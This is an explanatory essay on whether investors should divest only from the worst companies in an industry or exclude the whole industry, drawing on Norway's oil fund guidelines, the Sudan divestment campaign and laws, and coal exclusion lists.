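# Targeted Divestment from the Worst Companies or Exclusion of a Whole Industry

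## Two ways to choose which companies to divest from

Divestment means selling, or refusing to buy, a company's shares or bonds for ethical reasons. Universities, churches, pension funds and state investment funds have used it against apartheid South Africa, tobacco, landmines, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. Investors can choose which companies to divest from in two broad ways. Targeted divestment excludes only the companies in an industry that are judged to behave especially badly or cause especially large harm. Whole-industry exclusion covers every company in the industry, regardless of its conduct.

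A single movement can shift from one method to the other. According to *Financing Our Final Hour* (2024), by Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, student campaigners at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania began in 2011 with a "sordid sixteen" of American oil, gas and coal companies with appalling records on human rights and the environment. By 2022, 1,508 institutions worth a total of US$40.43 trillion had pledged to divest from fossil fuels in some form. Some pledges covered only coal, while many covered the 200 companies with the largest reserves. The sixteen were chosen for their conduct, but the 200 are chosen for how much oil, gas and coal they own, so the longer list can include a company with a spotless record.

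### What a sale does to the company

When a fund sells a share on the stock exchange, another investor buys it. No money reaches the company or leaves it. A small part of the company has a new owner, and the business carries on. Newly issued shares and bonds are different, because there the buyer pays the company, and an investor who stays away withholds money the company wanted. (If other buyers take up the whole issue, the company still gets all of it.)

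An ordinary sale can therefore have an effect only through price, reputation or politics. If enough investors shun a share, its price may fall, which raises the company's cost of capital (the return it must offer to raise money). But a lower price attracts other buyers, and Max Carpendale, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that studies typically find short-lived effects.

A large fund that publicly refuses to hold a company's shares also sends a signal to the company's executives, its customers and other investors, and the signal is stronger when it tells them something new. The Graver Committee, which drafted ethical guidelines for Norway's oil fund in 2003, made this point in the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*, though it expected little effect on the share price. Kemp and colleagues think campaigners usually aim mainly to influence politics, by taking away an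 industry's social licence to operate so that governments can regulate it more easily. Tobacco companies are still profitable after decades of divestment, but in many countries they now face heavy taxes and limits on advertising, and Kemp and colleagues credit investor campaigns with part of that. It is hard to say how large a part, since doctors and health ministries were also pushing for these measures.

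### Three aims

People may divest to avoid complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. They may also want to change what a company does, or to mark a business as unacceptable so that a ban, a tax or a general refusal to deal with it becomes more likely.

The Graver Committee also considered using divestment as punishment, and rejected it. It thought the fund should sell its shares in a company only to avoid complicity in future wrongs, so a company that did terrible things but has since reformed can stay in the fund. Marking a business as unacceptable can feel like punishment to the company, but its purpose is also forward-looking.

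Each aim can lead to a different list of companies. Suppose five companies make the world's supply of a pesticide that drifts off fields and kills bees. Making it also produces toxic waste, which a factory can either treat or pour into the nearest river.

| Company | Pesticide made per year | Share of revenue from it | Waste | Response to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50,000 tonnes | 90% | Dumps it | Ignores them |
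| Birch | 10,000 tonnes | 80% | Dumps it | Willing to discuss a treatment plant |
| Cedar | 15,000 tonnes | 85% | Treats it | Will go on making the pesticide |
| Dogwood | 5,000 tonnes | 60% | Treats it | Has set a date to stop making it |
| Elm | 40,000 tonnes | 4% | Treats it | Regards it as a sideline |

An investor who doesn't want to be complicit in harm must first decide which harm they object to. If they object to the poisoning of the river, they have to divest from Alder and Birch but can keep the other three companies. If they object to the killing of bees, they have to divest from all five, including Elm, which is the second-largest producer in the world although its 4 per cent looks trivial.

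An investor who wants to change conduct should focus on Birch, which might actually build the treatment plant. The sensible course is to keep Birch's shares, set a deadline for the plant, and sell Alder's shares in the meantime to show Birch that the threat of divestment is real. Selling all five companies' shares would leave Birch with nothing to gain from investors by treating its waste, because Cedar already treats its own and would be excluded too.

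An investor who hopes for a legal ban on the pesticide has the opposite problem, because selling Alder and keeping Cedar suggests to legislators that the pesticide is fine if the factory is clean. Selling all five companies signals opposition to the pesticide itself. Some people still defend a short list, since the public is more easily angered by one notorious polluter than by five companies it has never heard of, and a campaign can start with Alder and widen later. Most investors have a mix of these aims and cannot serve all of them with one list.

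### From narrow to broad

Between the shortest list and the longest lie several other rules. A worst-offender list names the particular companies that a targeted rule selects. The campaign over Sudan in 2005 to 2008 worked from a list of this kind. A threshold rule excludes a company once a measured quantity, such as its share of revenue from coal, passes a set level. Conditional investment means holding a company in a harmful industry only if it has taken a stated corrective step; finance papers also call this tilting or best-in-class investing. Applied to the pesticide makers, the rules run like this:

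| Rule | Companies sold |
|---|---|
| Worst-offender list: dumps waste and refuses to talk | Alder |
| Threshold rule: 30,000 tonnes a year or more | Alder, Elm |
| Threshold rule: 30 per cent of revenue or more | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood |
| Conditional investment: must have set a date to stop | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm |
| Whole-industry exclusion | All five |

Threshold rules can fall almost anywhere on this scale. A revenue threshold of 95 per cent would select no company in the example, and a threshold of zero would exclude the whole industry. What a threshold measures matters as much as its level, as Elm's position shows. Norway's coal rule deals with this by using both relative and absolute measures. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), the rule covers mining companies and power producers that get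 at least 30 per cent of their income from thermal coal (the coal that power stations burn) or base at least 30 per cent of their operations on it. It also covers any that mine more than 20 million tonnes of thermal coal a year or can generate more than 10,000 megawatts from it.

Under conditional investment, the investor excludes a company until it has done something good, whereas under a worst-offender list the investor holds it until someone shows that it is bad. A company that nobody knows anything about therefore stays in the portfolio only under a worst-offender list.

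Engagement means pressing a company to change through letters, meetings or votes, with or without a threat to sell. It does not belong on the scale because it need not involve selling anything. Investors often treat it as the step before divestment, and Norway has recently moved in that direction. Under interim guidelines that the Ministry of Finance adopted in November 2025, the fund's ethics council now picks out companies for engagement instead of new exclusions. In October 2026 an expert committee recommended that the fund's manager, Norges Bank, generally try engagement first and exclude companies only if that fails, as NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, reported in *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

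### Degrees of complicity

Campaigners who want to divest from the "most complicit" companies assume that complicity comes in degrees. The most detailed account of those degrees is by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. In a précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, and each is fully responsible for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a crime long finished, are less than complicit, though they may deserve blame for something else.

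How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four things, according to Lepora and Goodin (2013) in the book itself, *On Complicity and Compromise*. One is how bad the wrong is. Another is how responsible the accomplice is, which requires acting voluntarily and knowing, or being in a position where one should have known, both that the act would contribute and that the thing it contributed to was wrong. Then come the size of the contribution and the extent to which the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the relation as a formula:

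blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility multiplies all the other factors, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame. Shared purpose is only added, so an investor who deplores what a company does and just wants the dividend can still have a positive score.

The formula can be applied to the pesticide makers with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. An investor holds equal stakes in Alder and Cedar, freely and with full knowledge, so responsibility is 1. Contribution is small, say 0.1, and shared purpose is 0. If the only wrong is dumping waste, with a badness of 0.8, the investor scores 0.08 for Alder and 0 for Cedar. If selling the pesticide is also wrong, with a badness of 0.6, each score rises by 0.06, to 0.14 for Alder and 0.06 for Cedar. Alder is still worse, but Cedar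 no longer scores zero. The formula doesn't set a score at which an investor should sell, so two investors can agree on every number and still disagree about whether to sell Cedar.

The contribution is the most uncertain number in that calculation. If selling a share takes nothing from the company, it is hard to see what holding the share gave it, and if the contribution is zero, there is no complicity to measure. The Graver Committee faced the same difficulty and answered it with the example of a bank robbery. Someone who holds the door open for the robber is an accomplice, even though the robber could have opened it alone. The committee concluded that owning shares in a company likely to commit grossly unethical acts may count as complicity, because the investor intends to profit from the company, forms a lasting connection with it and chooses freely to do so. It also held that benefiting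 from a wrong is not enough by itself to make someone complicit, since a robber's children are not accomplices merely because stolen money paid for their upbringing.

The committee's three grounds seem weak on Lepora and Goodin's definition, because they describe association with wrongdoers rather than a causal contribution. A better case for shareholders' complicity rests on their potential contributions, since they vote, choose directors, and may be asked for money when the company needs more. On this view, ordinary shareholders are complicit to a small degree, and those who buy newly issued shares are more so. An investor who keeps Birch's shares in order to argue for a treatment plant is also still contributing in the meantime. According to the online summary, Lepora and Goodin hold that in such cases a lesser evil may be the right choice but is still an evil.

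The scale often has to be applied both to the violation and to the company's part in it, because the company may be only an accomplice, as when an arms maker sells to a state that bombs civilians. Norway weighs how serious a violation is against how closely the company is connected to it. The Norwegian government's *Values and Responsibility* (2020), a committee's review of the fund's ethics, explains that a company that commits the wrong itself can be excluded for something less serious than a company that helps a third party.

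### Wrongful conduct and wrongful businesses

Much of the disagreement about Cedar is over whether the wrong lies in how a company runs its business or in the business itself. A rough test is whether the company could stop doing the wrong thing and keep selling the same product. A construction firm could stop paying bribes and still build bridges, but if the wrong is selling cigarettes, a cigarette maker would have to give up its product.

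Guidelines from Norway's Ministry of Finance separate product-based criteria, which cover tobacco, recreational cannabis and weapons such as cluster munitions and nuclear arms, from conduct-based criteria, which include serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption. The 2020 review said that conduct must be judged one company at a time, on documented facts about each, and that the ethics council should not recommend excluding a group of companies or a sector on these grounds. A company's refusal to answer questions could still count against it where the risk was already high.

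If the problem is how particular companies behave, selling the decent ones along with the rest is unfair to them and probably unhelpful. But decent companies do the same harm as the others if the business itself is wrong, and selling only the worst offenders then leaves most of the harm in the portfolio. Deciding where the wrong lies doesn't fully settle which rule to use. Someone who thinks a whole industry is wrong may still start with its worst company because that is the campaign they can win, and someone who objects only to conduct may exclude every company because outsiders can't check what happens inside the factories.

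Some businesses are also hard to classify by product or conduct alone. Norway added a product-based rule for coal and a conduct-based rule for greenhouse gas emissions in 2016, as the Norwegian government's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* records, and by 2020 the coal rule had already removed many of the companies that the emissions rule might have covered. The coal rule is itself a hybrid, because it allows a company to earn 29 per cent of its income from coal if the tonnage is modest, whereas the weapons rule covers a company that makes any landmines at all. Nuclear weapons may soon be harder to classify too. The 2026 committee proposed an exception for producers based in nuclear-armed states that are allied with Norway and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NHH. Excluding a company would then depend on where it is based as well as on what it makes.

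Investors now face this choice with artificial intelligence. In October 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Ellmen asked in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (2026) whether responsible investors should hold AI at all and, if so, which companies. Some investors already want to screen it out, as Aylward notes in *Can investors with ethical considerations really avoid AI?* (2026). Doing so thoroughly would be a large step, since seven companies closely tied to AI make up about a fifth of the MSCI World share index, according to Caldecott's *What do investors believe about AI?* (2026). The hardest case is frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and the frontier race among them to build more capable models sooner than their rivals. If the wrong lies in careless development,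 some developers are less at fault than others, and a careful one may deserve an investor's money. But if the race itself is wrong, even a careful developer takes part in it and gives the others a reason to hurry. Investors have to decide where the wrong lies before they can say whether safety practice should earn a frontier developer a place in the portfolio.

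## The Sudan campaign's case for targeting the worst companies

Everyone in the campaign over Darfur agreed that Sudan's government was committing the main wrong. Civil war broke out in Darfur, a region of western Sudan, in February 2003. According to Desai's *Genocide Funding* (2009), the government responded by recruiting, arming and paying an Arab militia, the Janjaweed, to drive out African civilians. Desai puts the dead at about 70,000 civilians, citing a State Department report on 2004, while the Senate Banking Committee's *Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007* (2007), a report on the bill of that name, gives 450,000 dead and another 2 million people displaced. Both houses of Congress declared the killing a genocide in July 2004.

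Foreign companies were at most accomplices of Sudan's government, which was using its income to make war. They drilled oil wells, built dams and sold trucks there. American sanctions had kept most American companies out of Sudan since 1997, so American investors mainly had to decide what to do about their shares in European and Asian companies.

The case against those companies rested on oil, which Sudan began exporting in 1999. Human Rights Watch found that the government's military budget for 2001, about $349 million, equalled 60 per cent of that year's oil revenue. Cash spending on the military had risen 45 per cent in two years. Those figures come from an earlier civil war, against the south. For the Darfur years the Senate committee had only a press report, in which a former Sudanese finance minister put the military's share of the government's oil profits at more than 70 per cent. This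 evidence doesn't show that oil revenue paid for any particular weapon, but the heavily indebted government did spend much more on arms once it had oil money.

### Hitting the government and sparing civilians

The first divestment policies varied widely. Some states passed divestment laws covering nearly every company with ties to Sudan, while some universities targeted a handful of companies at a time. In 2006 the Genocide Intervention Network, a campaign group, launched the Sudan Divestment Task Force to coordinate these policies, as the Task Force's director, Adam Sterling, explained in African Arguments' *Sudan Divestment Campaign's Goals and Tactics and the Corporate Responsibility*.

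In March 2006 the Task Force published its case for a short list, *Arguments for the Efficacy of Targeted Divestment from Sudan* (Miller and Sterling, 2006). In it, Miller and Sterling answered critics who thought divestment would make Americans feel better while making Sudanese people poorer. They argued that diplomacy had failed, partly because China and Russia, which sold arms to Sudan, were protecting it at the UN Security Council. Economic pressure seemed to have a better record. Sudan had changed its policy on terrorism after the American sanctions of 1997, and it had entered peace talks with the south after an earlier divestment campaign pressured the Canadian oil company Talisman into leaving. In both cases Miller and Sterling showed only that one event followed the other, which is weak evidence that pressure works.

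If pressure works, it should fall on the government, not on farmers. Miller and Sterling therefore proposed divesting only from companies that gave the government revenue or arms, did little for the poor, and had no significant policy on Darfur. They exempted farming, which employed 80 per cent of Sudan's workforce, and companies that provided only health care, education, relief or religious services. They also exempted most makers of consumer goods.

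Oil met all their criteria. It supplied much of the government's new revenue, outsiders could not trace where the money went, and the industry had a history of abuses against people driven off oil-rich land. Very little of the money returned to the areas that produced the oil. In August 2000 the government announced about $3 million for development in the south, roughly 1 per cent of what it spent on the military.

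Power, construction and telecommunications were harder to classify, because a poor country needs electricity and telephones. Miller and Sterling judged that most of these projects served Khartoum and its ruling circle. They cited Eric Reeves, an independent researcher on Sudan, who said these industries operated in a country as big as the United States east of the Mississippi but benefited an area the size of Delaware. A company in these industries could stay off the list by showing a commitment to the neglected regions or by adopting a substantial policy on Darfur.

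Targeted divestment could still harm civilians, since a government that loses oil money may cut clinics before helicopters. Miller and Sterling replied that Sudan's government spent so little on the poor that it had little to cut. Foreign donors paid for most development, and divestment would not affect their aid. In April 2005 they had pledged $1.9 billion over three years, an annual average 44 per cent higher than the government's entire social spending in 2004. Miller and Sterling also described the campaign as temporary, unlike the decade-long one against South Africa, and argued that the good of stopping a genocide would outweigh the economic damage.

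The aid figures resolve much of the worry about clinics. The appeal to stopping the genocide works only if divestment changes Khartoum's behavior, because otherwise the poor are harmed for nothing. But even someone who doubts that divestment would work has a reason to prefer the short list, because driving out a company that sells seed hurts farmers and barely affects the army.

Miller and Sterling also compared the companies to IBM in Nazi Germany, and asked whether anyone would now worry about how divestment would have affected German growth. They conceded that the comparison was inexact. It supports targeted divestment better than general divestment, because IBM's products helped the Nazis sort their victims, which gives no reason to avoid a company that only sold shoes to Germans.

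The short list also had a diplomatic use. Many of the companies that met the criteria were from China, India or Malaysia, whose governments were resisting action against Khartoum, and several were state-owned companies or their listed subsidiaries. Miller and Sterling expected that a list dominated by these companies would make Beijing and Delhi see that their friendship with Khartoum was harming their own interests.

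### How the model law worked

The Task Force wrote its criteria into a model law for American states, aimed mainly at public pension funds. In Desai's summary, the worst offenders are companies that do business with the Sudanese government or on a project it created, bring minimal benefit to Sudan's underprivileged, and have no substantial policy on Darfur.

Pension fund staff need something more exact than "minimal benefit". Florida Statutes' *Divestiture by the State Board of Administration; Sudan; Iran*, which follows the model, supplies it with the term "scrutinized company". An oil or mining company that deals with the Sudanese government, or joins a project the government commissioned, falls under the term if three things are true:

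- More than 10 per cent of its revenues or assets linked to Sudan involve oil or minerals.
- Less than 75 per cent of them involve oil or mining work for the government of the south, which the law treats separately from Khartoum.
- It has failed to take "substantial action".

Power companies face a similar test, in which the 75 per cent applies to projects that bring electricity to marginalized populations such as the people of Darfur.

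The percentages apply only to the company's business in Sudan. Suppose a drilling company earns $5 billion a year, including $15 million from drilling Khartoum's wells and $5 million from selling water pumps to Sudanese farmers. Sudan supplies 0.4 per cent of its total revenue, but oil makes up 75 per cent of its Sudanese revenue, so it is a scrutinized company. If its Sudanese revenue were instead $16 million from drilling for the southern government and $4 million from drilling for Khartoum, the southern share would be 80 per cent and the company would be exempt. Florida's matching test for oil companies in Iran uses 10 per cent of total revenue. This company would fall well below that threshold, as Elm, the pesticide maker, fell below a revenue threshold.

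Two other kinds of company qualify regardless of their percentages. The first is a supplier of military equipment, unless it can show that its goods cannot be used for attack or that it has rigorous safeguards against their misuse. The second is a "complicit" company, which the statute defines narrowly as one that has directly supported or promoted the genocidal campaign in the previous 20 months, for example by helping to cover up abuses. In ordinary usage, and in Lepora and Goodin's, the word also covers an oil company that funds the army.

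Once a fund has found a scrutinized company among its holdings, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The fund writes to the company, warns that it may sell, and encourages the company to stop the operations that put it on the list.
2. The company has 90 days to respond. If it stops those operations in that time, the fund removes it from the list.
3. If it carries on, the fund must sell all the publicly traded shares and bonds of the company that it holds directly.

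An Alaska bill of January 2008, which followed the model, allowed some shares to be sold gradually. It required the fund's own staff to immediately sell the shares they managed, but gave outside managers nine months after a company was put on the list to sell half of theirs and another six to sell the rest. Legislators considered the bill along with a fact sheet from the American Jewish World Service (AJWS).

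Companies could also take "substantial action". Desai describes this as a plan to cease the scrutinized operations within a year, but Florida's text offers two alternatives. A company can undertake humanitarian work for marginalized Sudanese, if an independent third party certifies that the work is substantial relative to its business in Sudan. Or it can persuade the government to improve conditions materially for the victims in Darfur. An oil company that meets either condition can therefore keep producing oil for the Sudanese government without losing its American shareholders, which makes the model partly a form of conditional investment. Florida's definition limits this exemption to oil, mining and power companies and excludes arms suppliers.

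A "social development company" is one whose main purpose in Sudan is to provide humanitarian goods or services. Florida's definition covers medicine, agricultural supplies, education, journalism, food, clothing and general consumer goods. The model also exempts inactive companies, which hold drilling rights but do not use them. The Senate committee agreed, explaining that such a company usually brings Khartoum no revenue and may be keeping out a rival that would drill.

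The law has a large gap for shares a fund owns indirectly, through a pooled fund that an outside firm actively manages for many investors. Alaska's bill required only a letter asking the manager to consider removing the company or setting up a similar fund without it. Some investors went further. In December 2006 the Boston Foundation, a charity, decided to sell listed companies short, which means borrowing shares and selling them to profit if the price falls. Gains or losses on the short sales would offset losses or gains on the same shares in its pooled funds, leaving the foundation with no economic interest in the companies. This was practical because the foundation had only five companies to deal with.

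Finally, the law expires if Congress or the President declares that the genocide has stopped for at least 12 months, that Sudan has honoured its commitments, or that divestment of this kind interferes with American foreign policy. It also expires if the United States revokes its sanctions on Sudan. The expiry clause suits a campaign against what a government is doing, whereas someone who objects to a product, such as cigarettes, has no reason to expect the objection to end.

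### La Mancha and the Hassai gold mine

La Mancha Resources, a Canadian mining company, shows what the process could produce. According to Mining Technology, it owned 40 per cent of the Hassai mine in north-eastern Sudan, then the country's only gold-producing mine. In Senate testimony, Sterling (2007) called it the main foreign company in Sudan's mineral extraction.

It was an easy company to list. Gold is a mineral, the company had a contract with the government, and the mine was far from the south, so the southern exemption could not help. The Task Force marked it for divestment, and the company chose to negotiate. After some months it agreed, in Sterling's account for African Arguments, to do the following:

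- raise Darfur with high-level Sudanese officials
- make no further investment in Sudan until the government allowed the full deployment of a joint United Nations and African Union peacekeeping force
- make a substantial contribution to a humanitarian project in Darfur, which an independent third party would approve and verify

It also let outsiders evaluate its labour, environmental and security practices.

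La Mancha stayed in Sudan and kept its mine. Its humanitarian contribution matches one of the law's alternatives to leaving, and its talks with officials were at least a step towards another. Sterling defended the outcome by pointing to the company's contract. If La Mancha had withdrawn, the contract would have returned the mining operations to the Sudanese government, which would then have had the gold without a foreign partner to raise complaints about Darfur.

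That is a good reason not to demand withdrawal from this mine. But the Task Force had argued in 2006 for cutting the government's revenue, and nothing in the agreement cut it. The freeze on new investment could only stop it from growing. The campaign got La Mancha, a company the government might listen to, to improve its conduct and to protest. The evidence for this comes from the director of the organisation that negotiated the agreement, who had a strong reason to present it as a success.

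### Two dozen companies out of four hundred

More than 400 foreign companies operated in Sudan, according to AJWS, and campaigners considered about two dozen of them the worst offenders. AJWS contrasted targeting these companies with the "blanket" approach of the divestment movement against South Africa.

In January 2006, Amherst College in Massachusetts limited its divestment to a list of nearly two dozen companies because its trustees thought that the actions of some companies in Sudan might be neutral, or even beneficial, to people in an impoverished country. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, one of the trustees, said he saw little or no benefit, and enormous costs, in investing in the listed companies.

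Targeted divestment required someone to choose the two dozen companies. In July 2006, *Companies Warranting Scrutiny* (Miller, 2006) gave a preliminary ranking of about thirty publicly traded companies, starting with the worst. India's Oil and Natural Gas Company came first. It was a major producer in Sudan, and its finance director had just said he did not care whether California's public pension fund invested in it. PetroChina came second because of its parent company's operations in Sudan, although it pumped no oil there itself.

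Companies further down the list had weaker connections. The Italian company Finmeccanica had sold Sudan civilian radar, which Miller thought unlikely to have a military use. Cummins, an American engine maker, came last. It had a joint venture with a Chinese vehicle company, and an affiliate of that company had sold military vehicles to the Sudanese government. Miller put seven more companies in a separate group because he did not know whether they were currently operating in Sudan.

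The top of the ranking looks sound, but the middle and bottom rest on judgement, and Miller published no scores that companies could use to check their places. A state that drew up its own list could reach different results. Oregon, which the Sudan Divestment Task Force classed as following another model, started in December 2005 with four companies: PetroChina, Sinopec, Tatneft and the Swiss engineering company ABB. Seven months later, Miller ranked ABB about twenty-first.

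States relied on private lists of companies. The Treasury told the Senate committee that the federal government could add little to the lists that campaign groups were already making, and the committee concluded that states could use them. A small campaign group's research therefore influenced where large public pension funds invested. The main protection against mistakes was the 90-day notice, which gave a company the chance to show that the group had its facts wrong.

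Targeting also cost more than one might expect from such a short list of companies. Alaska's Permanent Fund estimated that the bill would cost it $10.9 million to $14.6 million in the first year and more than $8 million a year after that, although the sponsor put the state's Sudan-related holdings at only about 0.1 per cent of its investments. Most of the continuing cost would come from outside managers, who might charge more to run a portfolio customised for Alaska. A blanket rule would also require customised portfolios, so this is an argument against divestment in general more than against targeting.

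### The blanket law in Illinois

Illinois had already tried a blanket law. Its act of June 2005 applied to almost any company with a connection to Sudan, including those that owned property or employed people there, or traded with a Sudanese company. It exempted companies engaged in humanitarian work. Other companies had to certify that they had no such ties, so paying for a clinic in Darfur did not help a company that wanted to keep trading in Sudan.

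The act worked through both banks and pension funds. Illinois would deposit state money only in banks that made their loan applicants certify that they had no forbidden ties, and it withdrew $275 million from banks that did not comply. Pension funds, including those of towns and cities, had to sell their holdings in every forbidden company by July 2007. The forbidden companies included Coca-Cola, Eastman Kodak and Toyota. The Task Force wanted to leave alone companies like Coca-Cola that make consumer goods.

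A business group, the National Foreign Trade Council, sued along with eight municipal pension funds and some of their members. On 23 February 2007 a federal judge, Matthew Kennelly, ruled the whole act unconstitutional in *National Foreign Trade Council v. Giannoulias*. He praised the legislature's motives but objected to its interference in matters that belong to the federal government. He had different reasons for striking down each of the act's two parts.

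The banking rules conflicted with federal policy on Sudan. Congress had given the President power to waive or adjust sanctions, but the Illinois rules allowed no exceptions. They also covered parts of Sudan, including the south, that the federal government had by then released from sanctions, as well as the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, which federal sanctions did not cover. Because the rules put direct pressure on banks and their customers, Kennelly held that they intruded on the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs.

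The pension rules survived that objection because nobody had shown that they would have any effect. Kennelly called it "entirely speculative" whether Illinois funds' refusal to buy a company's shares would change the price, let alone the company's behaviour in Sudan. But he found that the rules violated the part of the Constitution that reserves foreign commerce to Congress. Illinois argued that it was only choosing its own investments, as any investor may. However, the act also bound municipal pension funds, which were run by local boards and not financed by the state, so Illinois was acting as a regulator when it restricted their investments. Kennelly could not exclude the municipal funds without rewriting the law, so he struck down all the pension rules. He expressed no opinion on whether a narrower version would be valid.

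The ruling is weak evidence on whether blanket exclusion is right. The court objected to the breadth of the banking rules mainly because it conflicted with federal policy. The pension rules failed because they bound municipal funds, and a targeted law that did the same would have had the same problem. A private university was free to exclude every company in Sudan, since these limits apply only to governments. Kennelly's doubts about share prices count as much against a list of two dozen companies as against a list of four hundred.

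In August 2007 Illinois passed a replacement law that applied only to the state's own five pension funds, according to the State of Illinois' *Gov. Blagojevich signs law prohibiting Illinois pension funds from investing in companies* (2007). The law gave companies time to comply and covered only the areas of Sudan still under American sanctions. But within those areas it applied to companies in any line of business, with an exception for humanitarian work.

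### The federal act

Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by giving states permission to divest. A 2006 bill about Darfur included a clause protecting state laws on Sudan, but the Senate dropped the clause (Congressional Research Service, 2007). After the Illinois ruling, Congress passed the *Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007* (U.S. Congress, 2007), signed on 31 December. It allows states and local governments to divest from companies in oil, power production, mineral extraction and military equipment. They must give a company written notice and at least 90 days before a measure applies to it. A measure that meets these requirements cannot be challenged as conflicting with federal law.

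The act also protects investment companies from lawsuits over divesting from the same lines of business, and requires federal contractors to certify that they are not in those lines of business. It does not require any state to divest.

| | Illinois act of 2005 | Task Force model | Federal act of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Almost any with ties to Sudan | Oil, mining and power companies that work with the government; arms suppliers; companies complicit in the genocide | Companies in oil, mining, power or military equipment |
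| What spares a company | Humanitarian work or having no ties | Serving civilians or the south, or substantial action | Serving civilians or the south, or suspending operations |
| Effect | Orders divestment | Orders divestment | Permits divestment |
| When it ends | When Washington rescinds its 1997 sanctions order | When the genocide has stopped for 12 months, or on other official declarations | After the President certifies that Sudan has kept five commitments |

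The Senate committee chose oil, power and minerals because they were the main destinations for foreign investment in Sudan, which reached $2.4 billion in 2005. It also included military equipment. Legislators wanted to stop a genocide, but the committee was cautious about giving a moral reason for divestment. Its report instead justifies divestment as a way for states to avoid financial and reputational risk. The committee said it chose this language because of constitutional concerns about states meddling in foreign affairs.

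President Bush signed the act but stated that he would enforce it in a way that did not conflict with his authority over foreign policy. Desai still concluded that the Task Force's model was constitutional, but that the new Illinois law was unconstitutional because it went beyond the four sectors. Legislators after 2007 therefore had a legal reason to choose the targeted model, whatever they thought of its ethics. Illinois later moved closer to the Task Force's procedure. Akin Gump's *SB 1761 Illinois requires state retirement systems to divest from Iran restricted* (2015) describes a law under which a state board lists Sudan-restricted companies and warns newly listed ones in writing before pension funds sell.

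The number of states reported to have divested varies by source. The Senate committee put it at 20 in October 2007. Three months later, JURIST's *US increases pressure on Sudan via Accountability and Divestment Act* (2008) put it at 22, 15 of which followed the Task Force's model, while the sponsor of Alaska's bill still put it at 20. Desai counted 27 in January 2009, of which 19 followed the model and 8, including Illinois, had their own rules. Sterling later gave 29. The totals mostly rise with time, but the sources also seem to count different things. Desai includes New York and Vermont among the states with the model legislation, whereas the Illinois governor's office said both had acted without passing a law.

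### Whether companies should leave

Campaigners who worked from similar lists disagreed about what the listed companies should do. Reeves (2004), in *A Divestment Campaign to Stop Genocide in Darfur*, wanted them to suspend all business in Khartoum until the genocide ended and Sudan carried out its peace agreement with the south, partly because he thought the regime could not survive long without foreign investment. He also held that owning shares in a company that willingly does business with a genocidal government is wrong in itself, whatever effect selling them might have.

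Taken literally, that principle covers far more than two dozen companies, because a soft-drink maker that signs a contract with Khartoum also does business with it. In practice, Reeves concentrated on a few companies, including Siemens, Alstom and Sinopec, and praised institutions that used short lists. He seems to have accepted a short list as a tactic, whereas the Task Force thought one was right because the other companies did little harm or did some good.

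Sterling said in African Arguments that the campaign aimed to improve corporate responsibility and that the Task Force "very rarely" recommended withdrawal. Investors were to sell shares only in companies that refused to engage. A Canadian partner of the Task Force went further in remarks on openparliament.ca, rejecting any embargo or boycott and saying that companies not on the list of highest offenders should be encouraged to invest in Sudan.

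The Task Force had earlier put more emphasis on companies leaving Sudan. In March 2006 Miller and Sterling counted the departure of Talisman and other oil companies as a success, and mentioned with approval that Xerox was ending its relationship with its distributor in Khartoum. The model law can support either emphasis. Its warning letter encourages a company to stop the listed operations, and the first form of substantial action is a plan to do so within a year. Reeves wanted more than this, because a company could close its oil business and keep selling medicine or food, but the Task Force asked less of La Mancha, which took the humanitarian route and kept mining gold. On Reeves's principle, an investor should still have sold La Mancha's shares.

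## Coal-first and worst-emitter lists in fossil fuel divestment

The Sudan campaigners could leave most companies alone because most did little for Khartoum's army. Fossil fuel campaigners cannot exempt companies so easily, because every company that sells coal, oil or gas adds to global warming. Anyone who wants a short list has to explain why some of these companies are worse than others. Campaigners and investors have compared them by the fuel they sell, the reserves they own, the share of their revenue from the dirtiest fuels, and their behavior.

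### What the lists measure

The Swarthmore students chose the companies in their 2011 "sordid sixteen" for their conduct. Fossil Free Indexes, a research firm, instead compiled its Carbon Underground 200 from the hundred publicly traded coal companies and the hundred publicly traded oil and gas companies with the largest reserves, ranked by the carbon dioxide that burning those reserves would release. Outsiders can check such a ranking against company accounts, but it omits state companies with no listed shares and power companies that burn coal they don't own.

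Stanford University chose which companies to divest from by type of fuel. In 2014 its trustees decided to divest from companies whose primary business was mining coal, about 100 worldwide (Brest, Satz and colleagues, 2024, *Draft Report of the Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education*). Other campaigners also targeted tar sands, the oil-bearing sands of western Canada. Fossil Free Penn's *Proposal for Coal and Tar Sands Divestment* (2018) called both industries a moral evil and used data from Fossil Free Indexes to pick the companies. The combination is now common enough that the Divestment Database, which records investors' commitments, labels some of them "Coal and Tar Sands Only".

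Few large companies sell only one fuel, so investors usually need a threshold to decide which ones count as coal companies. In 2017 Columbia University's trustees set theirs at 35 per cent of revenue from thermal coal, according to CleanTechnica's *Divestment From Fossil Fuels* (2017). The exclusion list that the Danish pension company Velliv (2025) adopted in December 2025 uses 5 per cent. Velliv would therefore exclude a mining company that earns a fifth of its revenue from thermal coal, while Columbia would not.

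Urgewald, a German environmental group, combines relative and absolute limits in its Global Coal Exit List, as Norway's fund does, to catch very large companies for which coal is a small part of the business. The list began in 2017 with the same limits as Norway's fund. In 2020 Urgewald lowered them to 20 per cent of revenue or power generation, 10 million tonnes of coal a year and 5,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. It also lists companies that plan new coal mines, power stations or transport links, however small their present coal business.

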